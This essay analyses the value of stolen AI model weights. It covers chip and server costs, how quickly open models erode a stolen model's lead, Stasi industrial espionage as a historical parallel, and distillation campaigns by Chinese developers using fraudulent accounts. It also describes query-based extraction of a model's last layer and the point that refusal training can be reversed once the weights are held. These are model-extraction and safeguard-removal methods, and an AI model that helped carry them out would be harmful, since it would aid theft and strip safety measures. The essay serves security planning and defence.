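A thief with the weights has the whole model at full quality. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the advantages of published weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and most of them apply to stolen weights too. The holder can run the model privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing power. The developer can't change or withdraw the copy.

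A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users, because these all depend on controlling access to the model. The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is in the weights, but AISI says that someone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily.

An intelligence service may value the privacy of running its own copy most. The developer of a hosted model can see every question a customer asks, so a hosted model is poorly suited to secret work such as breaking another country's codes.

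Stolen weights don't come with the developer's training data, staff or experiments. Experiments use most of the computing power at AI companies, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A thief can work out the model's size and layout from the file, but not which alternatives the developer tried or why they failed. When the developer releases a better model, the thief has to steal again or catch up on its own.

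A stolen model can still help with those efforts by writing training examples for the thief's own models and grading their answers, without account limits or monitoring.

### Why the thief needs chips

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Model weights and chips are an extreme case, because the weights are useless without chips.

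Take a one-terabyte model. A server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and the text it is working on. Suppose that such a server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, and that the busiest moments need three times the average capacity. If a million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, or about 15 pages, then

servers = 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ (86,400 × 10,000) ≈ 35

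where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens. The last row of the table assumes a million tokens per user per day. The prices are roughly those in the United States in mid-2026 and on China's grey market that November.

| Use of the model | Servers | Cost at $550,000 each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working copy | 1 | $550,000 | $3 million |
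| A million people who each receive 15 pages a day | 35 | $19 million | $105 million |
| A million people with busy AI agents | 3,500 | $1.9 billion | $10 billion |

The weakest assumption is the speed of the server, which varies a lot with the design of the model and the skill of the engineers. The true number of servers could easily be several times higher or lower. The costs also leave out buildings, electricity and networking equipment.

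A spy agency can do a lot with very little hardware. At 10,000 tokens a second, one server produces 864 million tokens a day. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so one server could run at least eight attempts a day.

A company that wants to sell the stolen model to millions of customers needs thousands of servers. Export controls on chips therefore reduce the commercial value of stolen weights much more than their value for espionage. Even a state with plenty of servers has to divert them from other uses, such as its own companies' research.

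### How fast the value falls

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once anyone can download one that is just as good. Epoch AI measured how long this takes using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, compared with the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025.

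That test favors open models, because a model can count as having caught up while its score is still somewhat lower. If the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the average delay would be six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may also be too low because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and because leading companies don't always release their best closed models.

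A separate comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four months, the true delay would be nearly eight months. But according to the same comparison, some private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because the testers use outside hosting companies that run the models badly.

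AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

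Later figures suggest that open models have stopped catching up with closed ones at hacking. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A thief can't count on the whole delay:

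months of lead left = delay − age of the model when stolen − time needed to get it running

If someone steals a two-month-old model and takes a month to get it running, they have a one-month lead if open models take four months to match a frontier model, and a four-month lead if they take seven. Slowing a theft down can therefore be almost as good as preventing it. In calculations by Brown and colleagues, a thief who hid a heavily compressed model in a text-only service's answers needed about six months to copy it. By then, an open model would match the average frontier model.

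Open models are already good enough to reduce the commercial reward for theft. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Open models may also be cheaper to use. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both always solved, and put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

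### Rare abilities and faster research

A model's average score across many tests is a poor guide to its value if it can do one dangerous thing that no other model can. For example, if it can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever holds it can break into networks until somebody fixes them. The files they copy and any hidden access they leave behind will still be useful when an equally good model is free.

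The average delay is also a poor guide to how long such an ability stays rare. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months is based on open models that matched closed ones released before those jumps, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch AI found that the delay between American and Chinese models had ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

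A developer can also keep its best model from the public for months. Someone who steals that model before its release gets a longer lead than these figures imply.

A stolen model that speeds up AI research can also have lasting value. If it lets the thief do research 50 per cent faster, the thief can do six months' worth in four months, and keeps the extra two months of progress after the model is obsolete. The gain grows if the thief uses that progress to build a model that speeds up research further.

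In April 2026 Epoch thought such gains were noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The gains also depend on chips, since an AI research assistant that suggests ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a laboratory that lacks the chips to run them.

### What East Germany gained

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured what East Germany gained from two decades of stealing Western technology. It used a database kept by the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the country's security ministry, which recorded the scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied.

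It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with its arrival date, the source's registration number and keywords for its content. In Glitz and Meyersson (2017), a draft of the same study, the researchers assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where they could, to work out how much stolen information each industry received every year.

They compared these flows with total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the formula

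Y = A × F(K, L)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. If two factories have the same machines and number of workers but one produces twice as much, its *A* is twice as high. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the gap between West and East German productivity narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information. They allowed for the original gap and for each country's own research, measured by patent applications.

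The gap did narrow more in those industries. The published study estimates that by the end of the Cold War, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower without the espionage. If East German productivity had been 40 per cent of the West's, for example, it would have been about 35 per cent without the spies.

The Stasi might have sent more spies after industries that were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and separately looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information also had no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed countries, as expected if East Germany didn't share it with them.

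Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items. Industries already close to the West German level benefited more, presumably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. This suggests that a country with strong AI companies would gain more from stolen AI technology than one without them.

However, espionage didn't close the gap. About two-thirds of the items that the researchers could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet the 2017 draft put that industry's productivity gap at 416 per cent in 1989, more than twice the average. It estimated that the gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage. The electronics figures are tentative because the published study revised the overall estimate.

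Espionage seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued that the Stasi's technology programme failed because science needs openness and the programme depended on secrecy. Glitz and Meyersson confirm part of her argument but consider the programme a success overall because productivity rose.

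A state that relies on stolen AI models could likewise neglect the skills it needs to build its own. But the comparison is limited because East German engineers had to turn documents and samples into working products, whereas a stolen model works as soon as it is on suitable servers. The study also measures civilian productivity, so it leaves out whatever the Stasi's military information was worth.

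### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation offers a way to copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. A company sends a strong model (the teacher) a large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. For each token in the teacher's answer, training reduces

−log(probability that the student gives to that token)

This number is close to zero when the student assigns the teacher's token a probability close to one, and large when it assigns a low probability. After millions of adjustments to reduce this number, the student tends to answer as the teacher would. The company can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or create tasks for it to practise on. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model against its owner's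 terms.

The student doesn't end up with the teacher's weights, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that queries could recover one part of them, the last layer, almost exactly. A language model's last layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of scores, but they can vary in only *h* independent ways, so someone who collects enough of them can work out *h* and the layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

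The researchers did this for two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the value of *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that had made the attack possible. The attack did not recover any of the many earlier layers, and nobody has publicly shown how to recover a whole frontier model this way.

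### The campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed account by a company that says it was a target. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

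That is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, and Anthropic used other data from the requests to trace them to particular researchers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

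OpenAI and Google also reported distillation in February. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the legal website Lawfare. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

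In the US advisory that named six Chinese companies in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, saying that the companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Many requests went through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide their customers' locations. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

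The agencies want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one. Warning signs include an account that works around the clock and a new subscription that reaches its limit immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes suggested defences, including shortening the reasoning shown to users, adding small random changes to answers and quietly switching a suspect to a weaker model.

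These defences could harm honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. If the provider secretly gives every flagged account worse answers, most of those affected will be honest customers. The agencies do recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since their tests could otherwise be misleading.

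### Is distillation theft?

A distiller takes no file and usually pays for the model's answers, though American companies and officials often call distillation theft. The clearest wrong is breach of contract, because the providers' terms forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models. Copyright probably doesn't help the providers much, since American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human creativity. US trade-secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. A court might therefore care more about a distiller's use of false accounts than about the training.

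Critics also point out that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. That weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it doesn't give a competitor permission to use fraudulent accounts.

According to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot answered the accusation about Kimi K3 by pointing out that it released the model only 37 days after Fable 5, which it considers too little time to train a leading model. This is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out the agencies' narrower claim, because a company can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, which can take only weeks.

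DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that its R1 model hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data from the web would include text written by other companies' models.

### How much distillation contributes

Epoch's essay gives the most careful public estimate of how much distillation helps. It concludes, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a company needs to reach broadly similar ability by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. So distillation could explain why such companies stay fairly close to the frontier, but probably wouldn't let them catch up.

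A small student can't learn everything a large teacher can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Students may also do well on the tests their makers chose but worse on other tasks. A company that wants a model to reason well on many kinds of task also has to train it by trial and error, which takes more computing power.

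The amount of data differs greatly between the accused companies. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total little more than 1 billion tokens. Anthropic's figures are therefore much better evidence that Claude contributed heavily to MiniMax's models than that it did to DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

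Anthropic argues that distillation explains much of Chinese companies' apparent progress, and that critics of export controls wrongly credit that progress to innovation. Anthropic has long supported the controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Outside researchers could help settle the question by training two copies of the same open model with the same computing power, adding distilled answers to the training data of only one, and comparing them on private tests.

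### Four ways to the same ability

Some sceptics think guarding weights is pointless because a state can also get a model's capabilities by distilling it, stealing the know-how behind it or waiting for an open equivalent. The dollar figures in the table are rough. The cost of distillation assumes 100 billion tokens at $15 per million.

| Route | Cost | Delay | What the state gets | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
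| Steal the weights | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one, plus servers | Hours to years for the copying, then perhaps weeks to get it running | The whole model, but not the ability to build the next | Failure, exposure, penalties, a sabotaged copy |
| Distil the model | About $1.5 million for the answers, plus training | Weeks to months after release | Some of the model's abilities, often in weaker form | Blocked accounts, spoiled answers, sanctions |
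| Steal the know-how | A bribe or a salary, plus the cost of training a model, which can reach hundreds of millions | Months, including about three for a training run | Possibly an equal model and better successors | Arrest of the insider, failed training runs |
| Wait for an open model | Servers only | Four to seven months on average, longer for rare abilities | A different model of similar average ability, with its weights | Developers may stop publishing |

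Know-how also spreads without theft. Epoch notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But anyone who copies a method still has to pay for the training run, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense.

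The sceptics are right about a model that the public can already use and that offers nothing unusual. Suppose a state values a lead over free models at $100 million a month, and an open model will catch up in four months. Stealing the model on its release day would be worth $400 million if the state had no alternative. If distilling the model could give the state three-quarters of the monthly value within two months, the theft would add $100 million in each of the first two months and $25 million in each of the next two, or $250 million in total. That is still substantial, but a thief who needs four months to copy the file gets none of it.

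A model that few people may use can be worth more to steal, because the state can't send it millions of questions and open models may take much longer to match it. If they took 14 months, the longest gap Epoch found between American and Chinese models, the theft would be worth $1.4 billion at the same monthly value. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the state could spend up to $14 million on an attempt, compared with $2.5 million for the public model. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore guard its unreleased and restricted models first, along with any public model that shares their weights.

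These routes also affect one another. If Chinese developers of open models do rely heavily on distillation, better defences against it will also slow their progress. Waiting for a comparable open model would then take longer, so stolen weights would hold their value longer. That would add to the shift towards stealing weights that Anthropic already expects as distillation gets harder.
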